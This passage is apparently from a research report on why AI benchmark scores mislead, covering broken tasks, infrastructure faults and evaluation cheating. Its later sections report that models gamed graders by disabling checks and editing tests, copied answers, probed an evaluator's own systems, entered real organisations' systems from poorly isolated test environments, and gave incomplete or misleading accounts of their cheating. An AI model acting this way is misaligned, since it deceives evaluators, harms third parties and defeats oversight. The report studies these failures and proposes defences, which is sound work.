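A figure like 83.6% isn't a real ceiling, because models can pass some tasks that have been judged broken. On SWE-bench Pro, a model that failed all 249 tasks the engineers judged broken could score at most 65.9%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of those tasks. Tests that check too little would make some of them easier to pass. Other passes may have come from lucky guesses or from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis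 had already dropped the benchmark after catching models taking solutions from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI has an interest in attributing its models' failures to flawed benchmarks. However, its audit of SWE-bench Verified gave specific examples that anyone can check, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro also reported lenient tests, which can inflate its own models' scores.

### FrontierMath

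Both coding benchmarks reused material that people had written for another purpose, whereas mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specifically for it, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also gave a random sample a second review and found errors in about one problem in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

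Epoch AI's notices don't explain why the second reviews found so few errors, but the most likely reason is that the problems are so hard. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads a solution and finds it plausible can miss an error that solving the problem from scratch would reveal. Strong models can now attempt each problem many times, and when they repeatedly agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking.

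The FrontierMath corrections raised scores but left the models in roughly the same order, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements. Truong and colleagues describe an earlier revision of GSM8K that changed the rankings more, moving DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. The best models answer nearly every sound GSM8K question correctly, so the faulty questions had largely determined their order.

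### How item statistics flag suspect tasks

Nobody can carefully review every question in a benchmark of thousands. Truong and colleagues adapted for language models a method that psychologists who design exams use to decide which questions to check first. People who do well on the whole exam should also tend to do well on each question, so if strong candidates get a question wrong and weak ones get it right, the question may be flawed.

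The *item-total correlation* measures how closely models' results on one question match their total scores. Suppose six models have total scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If only the top three answer a question correctly, the correlation between that question and the total is about +0.88. If only the bottom three do, it is about −0.88, and an expert should read the question.

One AIR-Bench prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype by asking, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) in the technology business. Models that took the word literally and wrote about a bird got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

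The mathematical justification starts from the common practice of summing up a model with its average score. If the total really does capture everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then ability is a single number θ, and the chance of a correct answer must follow the *Rasch model*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where z is the difficulty of the question. This chance rises with θ for every question, so no two questions can be negatively correlated across models, and no question can be negatively correlated with the total. A negative estimate therefore means that the question is faulty, that the benchmark measures more than one ability, or that the sample of models was unlucky.

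For the expert review, Truong and colleagues used *tetrachoric correlation* to flag the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. This statistic assumes that a hidden continuous quantity underlies each right-or-wrong mark, and it estimates how strongly two such quantities are related. On the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers found real flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). An earlier revision of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random sample of 50 would contain about four or five invalid questions. The method also led a reviewer to 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier revision had missed.

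The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were faulty. It is not the share of faulty questions that the method finds, which is harder to know. Some faults leave no statistical trace:

- If every model fails a question, its marks don't vary and the correlation is undefined. Impossible tasks can escape for this reason.
- If a test is merely too lenient, strong models may still pass it more often than weak ones, and the correlation looks normal.
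- If most models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will agree with one another and with a wrong key.

A sound question can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest.

Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Collecting that many results is practical for multiple-choice questions but expensive for agents. The τ-Bench study had only 13 models and applied the same idea informally, by looking for tasks on which better agents did worse.

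A language model can shorten the work further by reading each question with its answer key and some sample answers. OpenAI's o1 did this for the 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it flagged as invalid were invalid. People still have to make the repairs. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) that the response from benchmark developers has been "mixed", with many reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

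### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Statistical checks require results from many models, so they come too late to help someone still building a test. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist partly for use at that stage. The checklist draws on 17 agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience.

Its section on task validity asks developers to verify the answer key and the task setup and, if possible, to write an automatic solver to prove that each task can be done. It also asks them to investigate odd results from trial runs, such as agents repeatedly failing an easy task, which may be impossible, or succeeding only on the hard tasks, which may mean they found a shortcut. Other items cover tools, websites and leftover data, where faults in the code that runs the test can also make tasks impossible or create shortcuts.

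The requirements for outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades:

| Grading method | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Text matching | Accept equivalent wordings; notice words such as "not"; give no credit for guessing or for listing every possible answer |
| Language model | Show evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people; resist attempts to manipulate the grader |
| Software tests | Have people verify the tests; measure how much of the code they exercise |
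| Random inputs | Include unusual cases, and inputs that actually affect the output |
| Comparing the final database or files | Accept every result that a successful agent could leave; also check what should not have changed |

The last part of the checklist covers reporting, where all ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed fell short. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning methods, is one example of how to follow this part. Its developers release their code and data, document limitations, report variation between runs and compare the agents with published results. They also acknowledge that they have no scores from human researchers for comparison.

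Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark then in development, and the resulting fixes reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. But meeting the checklist's requirements does not guarantee a sound benchmark. SWE-bench Verified met the requirement for people to verify the tests, with three engineers reviewing every problem, yet at least 82 flawed problems remained. The checklist also gives every item one point, so a benchmark with a single disastrous fault can score higher than a benchmark with several trivial faults.

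### The risk of removing only the tasks that strong models fail

The τ-Bench and SWE-bench Verified audits both focused on model failures. This is an efficient way to find tasks where good work is marked wrong, because a task that strong models keep failing is either very hard or broken. But it misses tasks where bad work passes.

Fixing only some of a benchmark's errors can make its score less accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ten are impossible, ten have tests so weak that any attempt passes, and a model solves half of the 80 sound ones. It scores 40 + 10 = 50%, which is its true success rate. If an auditor reads only the failures and removes the ten impossible tasks, the score rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%.

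Mistaken flags raise the score too. If the auditor also removes ten of the 40 sound tasks that the model failed, the score rises to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. No mistaken removals of successes offset this increase, because the auditor never reads the successes.

Auditing only the tasks that one model fails can also bias comparisons in that model's favor. Suppose models A and B each solve half of the 80 sound tasks, and which tasks A solves is unrelated to which B solves. If an auditor reviewing A's failures wrongly removes ten sound tasks, A keeps all 40 of its successes and B loses about five. A then scores 57% and B about 50%, although they are equally good. OpenAI selected problems for its SWE-bench Verified audit based on o3's failures, so removing the problems it flagged could favor o3 and similar models.

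In a test of dangerous capabilities, it is still reasonable to audit the failures first, because the worse mistake is to overlook something the model can do. In a test of safeguards, the passes need closer reading. To measure progress or compare models, an auditor should review a random sample of passes and failures, preferably without knowing which is which, and apply the same standard to both. Correcting a faulty task, where possible, is also better than deleting it, because deletion tends to remove the hardest tasks and leave an easier test under the same name. Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 147 faulty problems.

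## Which software and infrastructure faults change a score?

A sound task with a fair grader can still produce a wrong score if the software around it breaks. An agent's run depends on its *container* (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), the tools inside it, the model provider's servers, and the code that grades and stores the answer. When any of these fails, the harness often records the same result as it would if the model had failed the task.

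METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole process, including elicitation and review, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Following a run through the harness

Missing software can lower an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default setup lacked. If a test allows internet access, an agent may install such packages itself, so the same omission can affect scores in one laboratory but not in another.

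The model then has to request each tool in a format that the harness can read. The UK AI Security Institute looked for problems with tool calls in 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The number of unreadable tool calls was negligible, but for three models, fewer than 75% of messages contained a tool call. Each time a message lacked one, the scaffold prompted the model to continue. These exchanges used up tokens and cluttered the model's context.

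Another model entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, and the harness counted them as incorrect answers. The institute had also set reasoning effort to "high", but two models used almost no reasoning tokens, so a table listing that setting would have misdescribed the test. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the rates for current models.

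Instructions can also conflict. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, accuracy fell when the benchmark's prompt instructed the agent to abstain but the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

Kirgis and colleagues also report that in many agent evaluations, tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks. Repairing the tools would not necessarily turn half the failures into successes. A tool error may come from a broken tool or from a model misusing a working one, and only a broken tool makes the score wrong. Agents also recover from many errors, so an error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. If half of the failed runs contained a tool error, but 45% of the successful runs did too, the errors would explain little. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing failed and successful runs in this way before drawing conclusions from any pattern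 in the logs.

Some runs produce no result. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Scoring code can have bugs too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes removing 15 of the 170 original tasks and changing the definitions of 40, generally because they were confusing, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. Mistakes in the analysis can also distort results when the scores are correct. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

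### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

The most careful measurement of an infrastructure effect began when Anthropic's scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the discrepancy to how the two systems enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended amount and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. A brief spike in memory use could therefore end a run on Anthropic's system that would have continued on the leaderboard's.

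Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (within noise) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

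Anthropic concludes that extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly make the test more stable. According to its data, most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. The scores alone do not establish this, because errors fell by 3.7 percentage points and the score rose by about 2, as would also happen if roughly half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded.

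Removing the limit entirely made the test easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than half of the gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. Agents could now install large packages or run programs that needed a lot of memory, so they solved tasks by methods that the tighter limit had ruled out.

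The effect had the same direction in other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, ten times each. Providing five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic reports no significance test for this increase, which could partly be noise.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This rule of thumb comes mainly from one benchmark, and the 6-point effect shows that the machines can also cause larger gaps. Anthropic's staff also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

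### How a fault can change the ranking

A fault can change how models rank, because the number of points each model loses depends on how it works. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing standard data science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics from scratch with the tools already installed. A tight limit favours the second group, even if both approaches would succeed with more memory.

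Time limits favour fast models. An agent that needs 300 steps takes 50 minutes at 10 seconds per step and 75 minutes at 15 seconds per step. With a one-hour limit, the slower run fails even if its actions are identical. Suppose model A can solve 60 of 100 tasks and model B can solve 55, but the limit cuts off 15 of A's runs that would have succeeded and two of B's. A then scores 45% and B scores 53%. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when most failures are interrupted runs, a small saving in time or steps can produce a large difference in accuracy.

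B's lead matters to a buyer who needs every answer within an hour. But if A was slow only because its provider's servers were busy that afternoon, the lead is not evidence of a difference between the models. METR does not publish exact running times for agents because the times vary so much with the provider and the setup.

Faulty scoring code can also affect one model more than another. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They do not explain the bug, but it may be the fault that Anthropic described in METR's tasks, where a scoring threshold penalised models for following instructions exactly.

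An error of 16% in one model's time horizon would be enough to change the order of close competitors. On its original tasks, METR lists time horizons of 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, a gap of 12%. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger (59 to 252 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but part of it comes from the choice of tasks, which the two models share, so it partly cancels out when they are compared, unlike an error from a bug that affects only one of them.

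Replacing a working harness can also shift results. METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran five models on the original tasks with both:

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
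| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times with Inspect. Some of the difference between these ratios is noise. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores on the two systems, and both did better with Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including the prompts, suited them slightly better. The size of the effect also depends on the tasks, since o3's time horizon on METR's newer and larger task set was almost the same with both systems (116 and 119 minutes).

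### Test environments that were not isolated

The faults above affect only the score, but a fault in a test environment's isolation can also harm people outside it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems because the test environments were not isolated as intended.

The organisations had not agreed to take part in a test. Even if the model takes nothing during an intrusion, the victim's staff have to spend time and money finding out what it reached and whether it left anything behind. The danger is greater in a capability test, where evaluators may have switched off safeguards that would restrain the public version.

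A run that leaves the test environment also stops measuring what the evaluator planned. The agent may use up its budget on a machine unrelated to the task and score zero, even though entering a live system may be harder than the task. Or it may find help outside and pass a task it could not have solved with the materials provided. The score can therefore be too low or too high, and it isn't directly comparable with the scores of models that stayed inside.

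The intrusion into a live system is some evidence of capability, since a live system is more realistic than a simulated one. But nobody chose the target in advance, recorded its defences or counted the failed attempts, so evaluators cannot calculate a success rate from it. They also cannot repeat the intrusion once the owner has fixed the weakness.

How much an intrusion reveals about the model's tendencies depends on what the model had reason to believe. If its instructions implied that every machine it could reach was part of the exercise, the run is weak evidence that it would attack a company it knew to be real. If the logs show that it noticed signs of a real system and continued anyway, that is a safety finding regardless of the score.

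Access to the internet and to the code's version history can change scores a great deal. The coding-tool company Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro after restricting the internet and blocking the version history. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from about 12 points to 19. Cursor made both changes at once, so the effect of internet access alone can't be determined from these results.

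### Keeping infrastructure failures out of the score

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between them should absorb brief spikes without making the task easier, and Anthropic suggests choosing the limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the recommended amount reasonable. With few runs, a real difference of 2 points can fall within noise, so the comparison needs a large sample. Evaluators should publish both resource levels, the time limit, and how the system enforces each one. Anthropic also suggests running public coding tests at different times and on several days.

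A single "fail" label hides the cause, so the harness should record why each run ended. One workable scheme is:

| What happened | How to record it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A server, connection or the harness broke | Infrastructure failure | Rerun with the same settings |
| The agent exceeded a published limit | Limit reached | Count as a failure under that limit, and report the number |
| The harness could not read a tool call | Format error | Find out whether the model or the harness caused it |
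| The model declined the task | Refusal | Report separately |
| The run finished with a wrong answer | Model failure | Keep the result |

Evaluators have to set the rule for reruns before anyone sees the scores. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts, and an evaluator mistakes a fifth of its ordinary failures for infrastructure failures and reruns them once. The reruns alone will raise its score from 50% to 55%.

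After fixing a fault, the evaluator needs to rescore or rerun every model in the comparison, including those that seemed unaffected. If only the scoring code changed, the evaluator can rescore saved answers. A change to the tools, memory or time limits requires new runs, which may no longer be possible. When METR changed its tasks and harness, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines results from the old and new setups.

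Before the first run, someone who did not build the environment should confirm from inside the container that it cannot reach an outside machine set up for this check. A system separate from the harness should record outgoing connections and stop the run if one goes anywhere unexpected. Clean logs from earlier runs do not show that the environment was closed, because they would look the same if it was open and no agent tried to leave. The check has to be repeated whenever the setup changes. If it fails, the evaluator should review every run since the last successful check, because an agent may have used outside help without causing visible harm.

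## What happens when a model passes without doing the task?

An agent that gets out of a badly isolated test environment may find the answer outside. Agents also find answers that someone left inside the environment, or satisfy the grader without solving the problem. Each of these raises the score even though the agent never used the skill being tested.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in November 2025, say a model commits *evaluation cheating* when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intentions. It includes shortcuts that break no stated rule, because they make the score just as misleading.

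CAISI divides cheating into two types. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the solution. Many coding tasks come from old bugs, for example, so an agent with internet access can look up the original fixes, which wouldn't exist for a new bug. A model may also have learned the answers in training, but CAISI treats that as a separate problem. In *grader gaming*, the model exploits a flaw in the scoring. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of a program's internal checks fail. It disabled the check instead of fixing the bug, and the tests passed.

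### CAISI's count of successful cheating

CAISI used language models to search its old logs for cheating, and people confirmed every successful case:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Type | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
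| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which can hide differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, in 1% of its runs. But on CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the tasks themselves were probably the main cause.

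*Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites work by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found a higher rate of cheating on Cybench, in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Much of the gap could arise because CAISI divides by all runs, including failures. If a fifth of runs succeed, 0.3% of all runs is 1.5% of successful runs. The two studies also covered different runs, and Stein, Brown and colleagues counted agents that overwrote tests.

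In CAISI's logs, failed attempts to pass without doing the task were much more common than successful ones. A Cybench task ends when the agent submits a *flag*, a secret string that proves it got in. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. Wrong guesses don't change the score, but a later model might succeed.

### AISI's count of attempts

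*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, defines cheating as an agent taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used a language model to check the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests for violations, and counted attempts whether or not they worked. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat.

All five models tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

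| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI calls these figures lower bounds too, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If AISI ran each model about 475 times, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more.

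These rates of attempted cheating are far above CAISI's 0.3%, but AISI's published scores may be unaffected, because attempts can fail and AISI's staff read the logs by hand before publishing capability results. To the best of their knowledge, they have not missed any successful cheating.

AISI misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for another way in. It wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI reports no damage but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. A broken task can therefore lower a score and may also lead a persistent agent to look for a way around it.

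Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check. They did not consistently report attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action.

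A cheating rate also depends on the opportunities in the test. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan measured the same behaviour in 25 scenarios of its own, where Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. *CheatBench* warns that a low score means only that the agent did not take the opportunities planted in the test.

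### What benchmarks allow and what models do

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find flaws in a benchmark and prove that they can be exploited. It examined ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and reported 219 flaws. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Its exploit for SWE-bench Verified made every test register as passed.

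Most of the damage came from flaws in the benchmarks' overall design. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, and others trusted results that the agent could alter. One such flaw can make every task exploitable, while a mistake in a single task has little effect on the score.

These audits show that a high score could be fake, but not that any published score is, because BenchJack was told to find exploits, while ordinary agents are told to do the task. To learn what ordinary agents did, someone has to read their successful runs. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues cite a report that it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. The model might have solved some of those problems without copying, so its real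 ability could lie anywhere between the two figures.

The largest audit of passing runs comes from the company Scale AI. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models judge 3,810 of them. They confirmed a violation only if the log showed a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, they counted the passed tasks on which at least one passing run contained a violation:

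| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

The main way to pass without doing the task was again to use the version history. Luo and colleagues warn that the runs differed in their access to the internet and to that history, so some of the differences in results may come from the setup.

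The fall in detected cheating among the newest models could also mean that they hide it better. METR raised that possibility about future models in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. That explanation seems less likely here, because copying from a version history normally leaves a command in the log whether or not the model mentions it.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

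METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would be under ten hours by the first rule, about ten by the second and over ten by the third.

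For GPT-5.6 Sol the results were much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. If it could have but took a shortcut, the estimate is too low, and a model that cheats a lot can look weaker than a less capable one that doesn't. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate under this rule, 11.3 hours, puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

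Discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as it did on the honest ones. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate is too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

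Counting cheating as success assumes that finding the shortcut shows the same ability as doing the task. When cheating is counted this way, the model passes so many of the long tasks that the estimate goes well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the gap comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule, which the data can't determine. All three also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule. Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, is therefore not a strict lower bound.

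The choice of rule matters this much only when cheating is common. If a model passes 50% of its runs and 0.3% of all runs are passes by cheating, the three rules give scores of 49.7%, 49.8% and 50%.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is weaker evidence than a working test run by METR would have been, because the scores came from the developer and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

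### Is finding the shortcut a capability?

One could argue that METR's third rule deserves more weight. Finding a loophole that the test's designers missed can take skill, and that skill may matter most in a test of hacking, because real attackers don't follow rules. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a related objection, that outcomes are what ultimately matter.

CAISI replies that people use a score to predict performance elsewhere, where the shortcut will usually be missing. An agent that passed by reading a later version of the code, which already contained the fix, will have no fix to read when it works on an unsolved bug. Counting such passes also penalises models that attempted the task as intended.

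The reply is stronger, at least for claims about the skill named in the task, because some shortcuts take very little ability. On CVE-Bench, even the older GPT-4o passed a task by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding. This shows that the model can knock an unprotected server offline, which an evaluator worried about outages should record. But it is no evidence that the model can write an attack for a particular vulnerability, the skill the benchmark measures.

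Taking a shortcut doesn't show that a model is unable to do the task. Claude Fable 5 had confirmed violations on 36 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Luo and colleagues compared. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 24 of those 36 tasks and had only four violations across all the tasks it passed, so it passed at least 20 of the 36 without a confirmed violation. It had no pass on the other 12. Fable 5.1 is a different model, so its results are an imperfect guide to what Fable 5 could have done, but they suggest that counting every pass with a violation as a success, or every one as a failure, would be wrong about many tasks. It is better to remove the shortcut and run the task again.

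### Closing loopholes without spoiling the task

Evaluators should first remove anything that gives away the answer, such as version histories, leftover solution files and unrestricted internet access. CAISI once found a flag in a configuration file in its Cybench setup. It now runs its coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests let agents install software and visit a short list of approved websites, because agents have legitimate reasons to go online, such as reading documentation. Blocking all access could therefore make a capable agent look weak.

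A repair can close one route and leave another open. Luo and colleagues found this in their repair case studies, where an agent could still reach the protected information by a different path. They recommend checking a repair in stages:

1. The evaluator repeats the recorded exploit on the repaired task and confirms that it no longer works.
2. The evaluator runs the reference solution and confirms that it still gets full credit.
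3. New agents attempt the task, and the evaluator reviews their passes by the same standard as before.

If no new agent passes honestly, the loophole may be closed, but nobody yet knows whether agents can still solve the task.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The grader should run outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't change the grader or the test results. Partial protection also helps. CAISI saw agents edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this never worked because the harness restored the original tests before grading. Hidden tests can also catch code written only to pass the visible ones.

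Isolation is hard to add to an existing benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones on most of the benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable after up to three rounds of repairs. BenchJack found no further exploits on two of those four, though another auditor might.

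### Rules the agent can follow

Some cheating results from poor instructions. CAISI did not originally tell agents on CVE-Bench that they must use the specified vulnerability. It also banned them from looking up additional information about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable, since human researchers do this. The new rules allow the source code, forbid published attack code, and state that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

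Clear rules make violations easier to identify, but they don't prevent them. Models broke the rules of AISI's tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether an action would violate the rules, then chose a different forbidden action. METR adds that the wording of a prompt or task can change how often a model cheats, so evaluators who compare models should give them all the same rules.

### Reading the runs that passed

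Even the designers of a good benchmark can't anticipate every exploit, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so evaluators also have to read the runs that passed. A small sample may miss the cheating. If 1% of passing runs involve cheating, reading 20 of them gives an 18% chance of finding a case, and evaluators would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance.

Language models can search that many logs. CAISI's searches became more reliable when it gave the reviewing models the intended solution, so that they could flag any pass that used a different one. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run and people check each finding against the agent's commands. An exploit counts only if the commands themselves show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than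 others.

Developers can apply the same checks to their own results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, says that all four agent benchmarks Poolside used were open to cheating through version histories or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked histories, reran its models and searched the logs for both kinds of cheating, finding no significant cases.

CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare, and adding an automatic check that marks them as failures when they are common. Either way, an evaluator should publish the number of cheating runs and the score under each rule, so readers can see how much the choice of rule changes the score.

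## What happens when the data or environment change?

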